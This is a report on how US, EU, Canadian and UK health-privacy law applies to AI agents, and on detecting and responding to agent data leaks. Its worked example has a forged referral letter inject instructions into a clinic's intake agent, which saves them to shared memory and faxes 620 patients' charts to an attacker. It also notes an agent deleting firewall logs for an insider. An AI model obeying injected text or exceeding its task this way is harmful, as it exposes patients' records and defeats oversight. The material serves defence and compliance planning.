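If the clinic rents its scheduling agent, the supplier is normally a business associate, and the two must have a contract before the agent receives PHI. Under section 164.504(e), the contract must require the supplier to use PHI only as agreed, protect it, report any other use, and return or destroy it when the contract ends, if feasible. The supplier must also bind its subcontractors, so it needs a similar contract with any model provider to which it sends chart text. A business associate is directly liable for many violations. The clinic can also be liable if the supplier was acting under its direction and was therefore its "agent" in the legal sense.

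The insurer is different because it receives the approval request for its own purposes. HIPAA doesn't require a contract between clinic and insurer about how their agents behave, so the two would have to agree voluntarily to shared rules of the kind Reid and colleagues describe.

An employee who uploads a patient list to an unapproved AI tool usually does so without the required contract with the tool's operator. The upload may then be an impermissible disclosure even if the operator never looks at the file.

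### What the Security Rule requires

The HIPAA Security Rule covers electronic PHI. Its technical requirements, in section 164.312, fit agents better than one might expect of a rule from 2003.

| Provision | What it requires | What it could mean for the intake agent |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Access only for "persons or software programs" with access rights, and a unique identifier for each user | Its own login, limited to the records it needs |
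| Audit controls | Ways to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic PHI | Logs of the charts it opens and the messages it sends |
| Integrity | Protection against improper alteration or destruction | Limits on which chart entries it can change |
| Authentication | Checks that a person or entity seeking access is who it claims to be | Proof that a request really comes from the insurer's agent |
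| Transmission security | Protection for PHI crossing a network | Encrypted messages to other organisations |

The rule's audit provision doesn't list what a log must contain, so a clinic might record every chart its agent opens but not the messages that pass the contents to other agents. The access provision requires a unique identifier but doesn't explicitly require the log to name the person the agent was working for, such as a receptionist. Delegated tokens would supply that name, but the rule doesn't mention them.

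Under the Security Rule, encryption is "addressable", which means a clinic must encrypt data if doing so is reasonable and appropriate. Otherwise it must document why not, and use an equivalent measure if one is reasonable. The rule doesn't list network segmentation. Section 164.308 does require an accurate and thorough analysis of risks to electronic PHI, followed by measures to reduce them to a reasonable level. Prompt injection is now a well-known risk, so a clinic that connects an agent to its EHR and leaves injection out of the analysis has probably not done a thorough one.

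### The Security Rule changes that are not law

HHS published a proposal on 6 January 2025 that would make these requirements much more specific. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*, it would require network segmentation, encryption and multi-factor authentication, in which a user proves their identity in more than one way. Higgins and Hafkey (2026), in *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*, list other duties, including:

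- an inventory of technology and a map of the network
- written confirmation from business associates, at least once a year, that they have certain safeguards in place
- a penetration test every year and a vulnerability scan every six months
- an end to the distinction between "required" and "addressable" measures

None of this is in force. HHS has moved its target for finishing the rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the work as a "long-term action". Physicians Practice's *Plot twist* (2026) criticizes the many podcasts and webinars promoting a "new HIPAA Security Rule" when no final rule exists. A supplier that tells a clinic HIPAA already requires segmentation is making the same mistake, though segmentation may still be the sensible response to the clinic's own risk analysis.

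HHS may drop parts of the proposal. It received nearly 5,000 comments on it, and Fierce Healthcare reports that a group of hospital technology executives and more than 100 provider organisations asked HHS to withdraw it, citing cost and unrealistic deadlines. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine suspects that HHS will keep only the less controversial measures that reduce risk the most. That is plausible, but the firm also inferred from the government's agenda that HHS would not act in 2026 to shorten the deadline for giving patients their records, and HHS did shorten it that year.

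### The new Privacy Rule and the patient's assistant

HHS had expected to release its Privacy Rule update in August 2026. It published the update on 19 November, with an effective date of 19 January 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by the congressional audit office. Providers and insurers have until 19 July 2027 to comply.

From then on, the clinic must answer a patient's request for her records within 15 calendar days instead of 30, with one possible extension of up to 30 days. The rule also defines a "personal health application" as a consumer-directed app that no provider, insurer or business associate manages (Pennic, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, 2026). Patients can have their electronic records sent to such an app when the provider can produce them in that form (Health Data Management, *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access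 through personal health apps*, 2026), and the provider can't charge for it.

An AI assistant that a patient chooses could fit this definition. If the same company ran the assistant for the hospital, the assistant would not fit, because the company would be a business associate and HIPAA would continue to apply. The patient may see the same brand and a very similar screen in both cases.

Once the data reaches an assistant outside HIPAA, the minimum necessary rule no longer limits what the company running it does with the data. According to HHS guidance on health apps, issued under the earlier rule, a provider isn't responsible if an app the patient chose later misuses the data, and it can't refuse her request merely because it distrusts the app's privacy practices. The provider can warn her, and it can refuse a connection that poses an unacceptable risk to its own systems.

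The clinic could also ask the patient what she wants to send. She has a right to most of her chart, but her assistant needs very little of it for this referral. A screen that offers both "this appointment" and "my whole record" would respect her right and expose much less, as long as she is free to choose either.

Verifying that the patient made the request is harder. *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, notes that the new rule bars identity checks that impede access when a less burdensome check is practicable, which should end demands for a faxed utility bill. But an attacker who has taken over an assistant also holds its valid credentials, so an ordinary identity check may not reveal that the patient didn't make the request.

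Kristen Valdes, who runs the health-data company b.well, has dealt with more than 40 patient portals for a daughter with a rare disease. Health Data Management reports that Valdes wants a single verified identity that works everywhere. That identity would save such families a lot of work, but anyone who hijacked an assistant holding it could request records from 40 places at once.

The rule creates another way for PHI to leave HIPAA's protection. Gayed describes a new permission, in section 164.506(c)(6), to share PHI without the patient's authorisation with social services and community organisations coordinating an individual's care. An agent that read the remark about trouble at home might propose contacting a housing or domestic violence service. The message could help the patient, or put her in danger if it reached the wrong household. The permission doesn't require the clinic to send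 anything, so a member of staff can decide whether to send it, preferably after talking to her.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main federal regulator of consumer health apps that HIPAA doesn't cover. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices, so a company that promises to keep health data private and then sells it can face an enforcement case. The FTC also enforces a breach-notification rule for many health apps.

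The FTC's 2023 case against GoodRx, which offers drug discounts, is the clearest example. The FTC alleged that GoodRx had shared users' health information with Facebook, Google and others for advertising, despite promising not to. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million and to stop sharing health data for advertising.

The patient's protection therefore depends heavily on what the assistant's maker has promised. If the terms allow the company to keep her records indefinitely or pass them to other agents, the FTC would have to argue that the practice is unfair in itself or that the terms misled her, which is harder than showing that the company broke a promise. Some states have stricter rules. Washington's My Health My Data Act, for example, requires companies to get consent before collecting or sharing consumer health data beyond what they need to provide the service the consumer requested.

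### The duty to share

A clinic that refused to deal with AI agents because of these risks could violate the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The act prohibits "information blocking", which means practices likely to interfere with the access, exchange, or use of electronic health information, unless a law requires them or an exception applies. The ban covers providers, developers of certified health software, and health information networks. Developers and networks face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and some providers can lose Medicare payments.

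HIPAA permits many disclosures without requiring them, but the information-blocking rules put pressure on clinics to make them. If another hospital's agent requests a patient's heart test results for treatment, HIPAA allows the clinic to send them, and an unreasonable refusal may be information blocking.

The definitions in these rules depend on whether someone can obtain and use the information, and they don't require a human to retrieve it. In December 2025, ONC proposed making this explicit by adding to the definitions automated access, including access by autonomous AI systems. Even without that wording, a clinic would find it hard to defend a blanket ban on agents.

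The security exception to the information-blocking rules allows a clinic to restrict access if the restriction is tailored to a specific risk, directly related to protecting the data and applied consistently. Refusing every AI agent would probably fail that test, but blocking one MCP server until its developer fixes a credential flaw would probably pass, as would applying the same limit on requests per minute to all software. The clinic can use its written risk analysis to support the restriction under the Security Rule and to explain it to anyone who complains of information blocking.

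A provider is also protected because it violates the ban only if it knows that its practice is unreasonable and likely to interfere with access. Being an insurer doesn't by itself bring a company under the ban, but some insurers have a separate duty. A 2024 rule from the agency that runs Medicare requires Medicare Advantage plans, Medicaid programmes and certain others to offer a FHIR interface for prior authorisation, generally from January 2027. The rule doesn't cover ordinary employer plans, which many 58-year-olds have.

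HHS officials regard sharing and privacy as compatible. Paula Stannard, who heads the HHS office that enforces HIPAA, is "convinced" that the new Privacy Rule will improve data sharing and care coordination, according to Hughes (2026) in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*. She is probably right in the case of a person who asks for one test result. Agents strain the arrangement because they can make so many requests, each lawful on its own.

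### The European Union

In the European Union, the main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), would still cover the patient's data after her assistant received it. The GDPR applies to the clinic, the insurer and the technology company that provides the assistant, though it exempts the patient's own private use.

Article 5 of the GDPR requires every organisation to collect data for specified purposes, limit it to what is necessary and be able to prove that it has done so. It has no general exception for treatment. A family doctor's software that prints the whole problem list on every referral could therefore be challenged in Europe, whereas the US minimum necessary rule doesn't apply to these referrals. The doctor could still argue that a cardiologist needs the full history, and regulators would probably give that clinical judgement some weight.

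Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies. A clinic can usually rely on the healthcare exception, which requires someone bound by professional secrecy to be responsible for the data. The maker of a consumer assistant has no such professional, so it would normally need the patient's explicit consent.

Under Article 25, the clinic has to build data protection into its systems and, by default, process only the data each purpose requires. An agent product that forwards the entire letter unless someone changes a setting has the wrong default. The duty falls on the clinic rather than the product's manufacturer, because the clinic decides why and how to use the data, so it has to ask for a better default when it buys.

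Under Article 28 of the GDPR, suppliers that process data for the clinic may act only on documented instructions and can't bring in another company without the clinic's authorisation. An agent that finds a new MCP server and starts sending it patient data could breach this article within seconds. This is a strong legal reason for an outbound allowlist.

Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, and lists pseudonymisation, encryption and regular testing among the possible measures. If an agent reads letters from outside the organisation, that testing should probably include prompt injection.

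The European Health Data Space, a separate EU regulation, will add duties to share. It entered into force on 26 March 2025 and applies in stages:

- **26 March 2027:** the regulation starts to apply in general, but most of the duties that affect patients and clinics come later.
- **26 March 2029:** the rules on patients' access and exchange between providers apply to patient summaries and electronic prescriptions. Most rules on reusing health data for research and policy also start.
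- **26 March 2031:** the access and exchange rules extend to medical images, test results and hospital discharge reports.

Patients will be able to see who has opened their data and to restrict providers' access to parts of it. The woman in the referral could hide the episode of depression from the cardiology clinic. Under Article 8, providers will not be able to see that she has restricted anything. This protects her from awkward questions, but it also prevents an agent from distinguishing a missing entry from a hidden one.

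### Ontario and the United Kingdom

Ontario's Personal Health Information Protection Act forbids healthcare providers from collecting, using or disclosing more health information than is reasonably necessary. In early 2026, after an AI note-taker joined a hospital's rounds, the province's privacy commissioner published guidance on AI scribes, which the law firm Baker McKenzie summarises.

Providers should assess an AI system's privacy effects before introducing it and update the assessment for as long as they use it. They should keep a list of authorised systems and their approved uses, and give a committee the power to pause a system. Suppliers should promptly report unexpected behaviour. Most of these measures would also apply to a scheduling agent. OpenAI took weeks to notify Services Australia, and the duty to report unexpected behaviour might have shortened that delay.

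The guidance deals with tools that record a consultation and draft a note. Baker McKenzie stress its provisions for human oversight by trained and independent reviewers. Such oversight suits a note that a doctor reads before signing, but a hand-off message between agents usually reaches the next agent before anyone could read it.

The United Kingdom has its own version of the GDPR, with similar duties covering data minimisation, suppliers and security. Clinicians also owe patients a common-law duty of confidence. In its 2025 guidance on AI scribes, NHS England tells NHS organisations to assess data protection and clinical safety before using a scribe, and to have clinicians review its output.

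The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data-protection regulator, published a report on agentic AI in January 2026. It said that organisations remain responsible for data protection in the agents they use. It also warned about purposes defined too broadly, access to more data than a task needs, and confusion over who is responsible when several companies supply parts of a system. The report sets out early thinking and is not formal guidance, so a hospital can use it to prepare questions for a supplier but can't rely on it to determine what the regulator will accept.

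### Whether agents need rules of their own

The UK regulator says existing law already applies to agents, and much of the referral example supports this. The minimum necessary rule covers the message to the scheduling agent, and the Security Rule has referred to "software programs" since long before language models existed. General wording also remains applicable as technology changes. HHS proposed its Privacy Rule changes in January 2021, and providers must comply in July 2027, six and a half years later. Anthropic published MCP in the middle of that period. A rule written in 2021 about the chatbots of that time would have missed most of what matters now.

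The case for specific rules is that a small practice can apply them more easily than a "reasonable" standard. Its manager can't easily judge whether a supplier's defence against prompt injection is reasonable, but could check whether the supplier has provided an annual written confirmation of its safeguards, as the stalled Security Rule proposal would require. Hospitals object that detailed requirements cost a great deal and may not suit every organisation. This objection is fair for the proposed deadlines but weaker for cheap measures, such as giving each agent its own login.

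A law that regulates AI may not cover leaks of patient data between agents. The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on listed high-risk uses, which include emergency triage and decisions about eligibility for public healthcare services. An agent that books echocardiograms probably falls outside those uses, even if it passes on a lot of patient data.

For providers and insurers, it is probably better to keep the general duties and have regulators explain how they apply to agents. HHS could state that a hand-off message is a use of PHI, and that audit logs should cover such messages and name the person for whom the agent acted. Ontario's commissioner produced guidance on scribes less than a year and a half after the incident there. Guidance can't do the same for consumer assistants in the United States, because federal law has no general minimum necessary duty for regulators to interpret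 once the data is no longer covered by HIPAA, so Congress would have to create one.

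## Detecting a leak, cutting agents off and notifying patients

Before a clinic can tell patients about a leak, it has to work out whose data leaked and who has it now. When agents are connected, it can do this only if it kept the right logs beforehand.

### What to record

The EHR's access log doesn't cover messages between agents. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun et al., 2026) reviews 90 studies and distinguishes three levels of logging: the whole run, each call to a model or tool, and messages between agents. The clinic needs all three, plus a record of what agents save to memory.

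| Event | What to record | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call, such as a chart lookup | Inputs, result, destination, the permission used | Which patients' data the agent fetched |
| Hand-off message | Sender, recipient, content | Which other agents have the data |
| Memory write | Which agent wrote it, and from which sources | Which entries came from a forged letter |

Every log entry should carry the referral's number. Fire Arrow suggests logging each tool call as a parent entry and linking it to the record reads it caused, so an investigator can trace a forged letter to every chart the agent opened while handling it.

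Every log entry should also name the agent and the person it acted for. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) makes this a baseline requirement and forbids agents from using staff accounts. The council is a coalition of US healthcare organisations that advises the government, and its guide is voluntary.

Wang and colleagues warn that even detailed logs may not be enough evidence. For example, the clinic's log can show that the agent sent pages to the fax company's tool, but not what the company's server did with them.

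### Logs as a store of patient data

A full log of hand-off messages contains any data those messages leaked. A clinic can reduce this risk by keeping two logs, one of which holds names, record numbers, destinations and a hash of each message (a short code computed from the text that changes if the text is altered). *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording hashes and sources for text that enters the model or its memory, and finds that this adds little delay compared with scanning the content.

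A hash can confirm that a saved letter is the one the agent read, but it can't show what a paraphrase revealed. The second log therefore keeps the full text, encrypted, and staff open it only for an investigation. Deleting it too soon would leave investigators without that text. Weill Cornell discovered its staff's uploads eleven weeks after the last one, when a 30-day log would no longer have had any record of them.

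Agents should be able to add log entries but not read or change them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe an insider who asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. Text injected into the logs could also hijack an AI agent that the clinic uses to review them, as with Commure's auditing agent.

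### Signals of a leak

A planted record is a chart for an invented patient. Staff have no reason to open it, so it produces few false alarms, but a thief may take a long time to reach it. If a clinic hides 20 such charts among 400,000 real ones, an agent copying charts in random order would open about 19,000 on average before reaching a fake one. Lowering that to 600 would take more than 660 fake patients, who might then appear in appointment lists and statistics. A few planted records work better where a thief is likely to search, such as among patients with HIV.

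An alarm for unusual activity, such as a sudden rise in the number of charts opened, can catch theft sooner. But attacks are rare, so most alarms will be false. Suppose one letter in 10,000 is hostile, and the alarm catches 80% of hostile letters and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. It would flag about 100 ordinary letters in every 10,000, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. An attacker who works slowly can also stay within the agent's normal range.

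Comparing each lookup with the agent's task is probably the clinic's best way to detect a leak. Ordinary software can check whether every chart the intake agent opens belongs to a patient with an open referral, and raise an alarm at the first one that doesn't. This check misses a forged letter about a real patient, because the letter creates an open referral.

An agent's attempt to send data to a new destination can also be a sign of a leak, particularly if an outbound allowlist blocked it. When the cause is innocent, an insurer or supplier has usually changed its address. Checking destinations won't catch data sent to a permitted recipient, such as the insurer's approval agent. The clinic could scan those messages for information the recipient doesn't need, although leak detectors miss some of it and also flag clean text.

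### The response, in order

Suppose the clinic gave its intake agent access to every chart and let it fax any number. On Monday 1 March 2027, a forged letter hijacks the agent, which copies the attacker's instruction into shared memory and starts faxing charts to the attacker. The agent also attaches entire referral letters to 45 approval requests. On Wednesday 10 March, an employee checking the fax log notices a number that isn't in the clinic's directory. By then the attacker has 620 patients' charts.

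The clinic should then take these steps:

1. Revoke the agent's tokens and disable its EHR account. Some systems accept a revoked token until it expires, so revoking it may not be enough. Staff handle referrals by hand in the meantime.
2. Block outbound traffic, including faxes and messages to the insurer. The fax tool may use a separate credential that still works.
3. Preserve the evidence. Staff copy the letter, the model's input, the logs and the memory before they repair anything. They pause the agent instead of restarting it, because a restart can erase the text it was working from.
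4. Freeze shared memory, so that no agent can write to it or retrieve from it. Otherwise the scheduling agent might read the attacker's instruction.
5. List every agent that received data, starting with the intake agent's hand-off messages and then following each recipient's own messages.
6. Ask each outside recipient to delete what it received and to say where else the data went.
7. Search the charts for injected text that could restart the attack.

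Detecting the leak and cutting agents off take priority over notifying patients because each minute of delay could expose another chart. The Health Sector Coordinating Council wants hospitals to be able to stop an agent partway through a task, hold its pending actions for review and save its state for investigators. It asks them to test this at least once a year and to make sure stopping the agent doesn't harm patients.

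Someone also has to check whether the agent affected anyone's care, for instance by cancelling an echocardiogram. The council requires this clinical review, a fix for the root cause and new tests before the agent goes back into use. The clinic could include the forged letter in those tests, using a copy of the agent with no access to real charts.

The council's incident playbook is a template that leaves much for the hospital to fill in. It covers roles, evidence and notification but has no separate step for tracing data from one agent to the next, so a clinic with connected agents should add one. Digital Health Insights (2026) reported in September that the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, planned to release playbooks for security chiefs at health systems and insurers by the end of the year. The national cyber agencies tell organisations to develop and test procedures for agent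 compromise, but don't set out a sequence of steps. NIST, the US standards institute, revised its incident-response guide in 2025, but that guide covers computer security in general.

### Cleaning memory and charts

Deleting a forged letter doesn't remove what agents wrote after reading it. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave a system a secret code, had it save a summary and then deleted the original message. A single question recovered the code from the model Qwen2.5-7B in about two thirds of cases. It never recovered the code in matched runs where the system hadn't received it.

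The summary was designed to be a word-for-word copy, so the two-thirds rate is weak evidence about commercial products. The researchers also tested memories that held only the parts of a code and a rule for joining them. Three models rebuilt the code in 62% to 99% of cases, even though a search for the exact text would have found nothing to delete.

Recovery fell to zero when the software removed every summary that drew on the deleted message and rebuilt those summaries from the remaining sources. This worked because the benchmark had a complete record of each summary's sources, which is the reason to log sources at every memory write.

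*Forget the Lineage* (2026) proposes a stricter method, in which everything in the model's context when it wrote a memory counts as a source. Each memory's encryption key depends on the keys of its sources, so destroying a source's key makes everything derived from that source unreadable. The clinic would also lose some harmless memories, but that is acceptable for an agent's working notes if the charts are intact.

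Restoring an old copy of the memory may not be enough either. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that the server running the model can keep calculations from earlier text, which can still change the model's decisions. The clinic should therefore start a new session with nothing carried over. Restoring the memory also can't recall a fax that has already been sent.

Charts are harder to clean because a clinic generally has to keep its medical records, including the mistakes. Staff should review every entry the agent wrote after 1 March, since any of them may contain a reworded version of the attacker's instruction. FHIR lets staff mark a bad entry as "entered in error" while keeping it on file. The software that fetches charts must then exclude those entries, since an agent can recover forgotten information through its tools, as *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) points out.

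### Why deletion elsewhere is hard to verify

If the insurer replies that it has deleted the 45 letters, it may have deleted only the original messages, and the clinic can't inspect the insurer's systems to check. Summaries, search indexes and backups could still contain the data, and the law may require the insurer to keep some approval records. The clinic can ask for written confirmation that covers each kind of copy and for the log entries showing which other agents received the letters.

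Consumer assistants have similar problems. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) gave five commercial products personal facts about two invented people, deleted all stored memory and chat history, and then questioned the products. On average, Claude still disclosed 2.1% of the tested facts, Gemini 3.7%, Copilot 10.4%, Replika 15.4% and ChatGPT 17.8%. Some of these facts concerned health. They used unusual details to make lucky guesses less likely, but two invented people are too few to rank the products reliably.

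The memory page that users can see was also incomplete. Direct questions revealed about 20 percentage points more of the facts, so a patient can't rely on the page to check what her assistant has kept. Asking the assistant isn't conclusive either, because different questions brought out different facts. A correct answer proves that the data survived, but an assistant that refuses or answers wrongly may still have the data.

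### When HIPAA requires notice

Under HIPAA, an impermissible use or disclosure of PHI counts as a breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that the data was compromised. HHS's *Breach Notification Rule* lists four factors that the organisation must assess to show this. The table applies them to the example.

| Factor | 620 charts faxed to the attacker | 45 letters sent to the insurer |
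|---|---|---|
| What the data was, and whether it identifies people | Names with full histories | Names with surplus history |
| Who received it | An unknown criminal | An insurer bound by HIPAA |
| Whether anyone acquired or viewed it | Fax receipts show delivery | The approval agent stored it; the insurer's logs may show who opened it |
| How far the clinic has reduced the risk | Not at all | The insurer confirms deletion |

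The clinic must notify the 620 patients. It might reasonably conclude that the letters sent to the insurer pose a low risk, if the insurer's agent did not pass them on. HHS doesn't explain whether an AI agent can "view" a record, but an agent that has stored a letter has at least acquired it.

The rule exempts inadvertent disclosures between authorised people in the same organisation if nobody misuses the data afterwards. This exception may cover an unneeded paragraph that the intake agent sends to the scheduling agent, although HHS wrote it for people. The rule also exempts properly encrypted data, but that exemption wouldn't apply here because the agent decrypted the charts before faxing them.

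The burden of proof is on the clinic, so without logs to show which charts the agent had sent, it might have to notify every patient whose chart the agent could reach.

The clinic must notify patients without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 days after it discovers the breach. If the breach affects 500 people or more, the clinic must also notify HHS within the same period. If it affects more than 500 residents of one state, the clinic must also notify prominent media there. The clinic reports smaller breaches to HHS once a year. The 60 days begin when the clinic knew of the breach or would have known with reasonable diligence, so ignoring alarms doesn't extend the deadline.

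### When the GDPR requires notice

The GDPR gives a European clinic only 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The clinic can send the details in stages, but it must tell patients without undue delay if the risk to them is high.

The European Commission has proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring organizations to notify regulators only of breaches likely to cause a high risk (LexBlog, 2025). According to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*, the proposal was still awaiting a committee decision in the European Parliament after amendments in July 2026. Clinics should therefore plan for the current 72-hour deadline.

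### When someone else's agent leaked the data

| Whose agent leaked | Who notifies patients in the United States |
|---|---|
| The clinic's own | The clinic |
| A supplier's, working for the clinic | The clinic, unless it delegates this to the supplier |
| The insurer's | The insurer |
| The patient's assistant | The technology company, if the FTC's breach rule covers it |

A supplier has up to 60 days after discovering a breach to tell the clinic, which then normally has another 60 days to tell patients, so patients could wait 120 days. But if the supplier is legally the clinic's agent, the clinic's 60 days start when the supplier discovers the breach.

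The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends contracts that require suppliers to report security breaches within 72 hours. This would help only after the supplier notices a breach. In the Medicare case, a deadline counted from discovery would have shortened only about the last four weeks of the 84-day delay. Under the GDPR, a supplier must tell the clinic without undue delay, and the clinic remains responsible for notifying the regulator and patients.

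### A timeline for the example

This timeline assumes that all 620 patients live in the same US state. It includes the GDPR deadline for comparison.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 March 2027 | The forged letter arrives and the agent starts faxing charts. |
| Wednesday 10 March, 10:00 | An employee finds the unknown number and confirms the leak. The notification deadlines start to run. |
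| 10 March, by noon | Staff disable the agent, block its traffic, copy the evidence and freeze shared memory. |
| Thursday 11 March | The clinic lists the recipients and asks the insurer to delete the 45 letters. |
| Saturday 13 March, 10:00 | A clinic under the GDPR must have notified its regulator. |
| Friday 19 March | Staff finish reviewing the agent's chart entries. |
| Friday 26 March | The clinic sends letters to the 620 patients and notifies HHS and local media. |
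| Early April | The agent returns to work with narrower access, after testing and clinical review. |
| Sunday 9 May | HIPAA's 60-day limit expires. |

If the attacker had taken 400 charts, the patients' deadline would be the same, but the clinic could wait until 29 February 2028 to report the breach to HHS. In either case, the clinic could break the rule by waiting until 9 May to write to patients, because it knew who they were by 11 March and the 60 days are only an outer limit.
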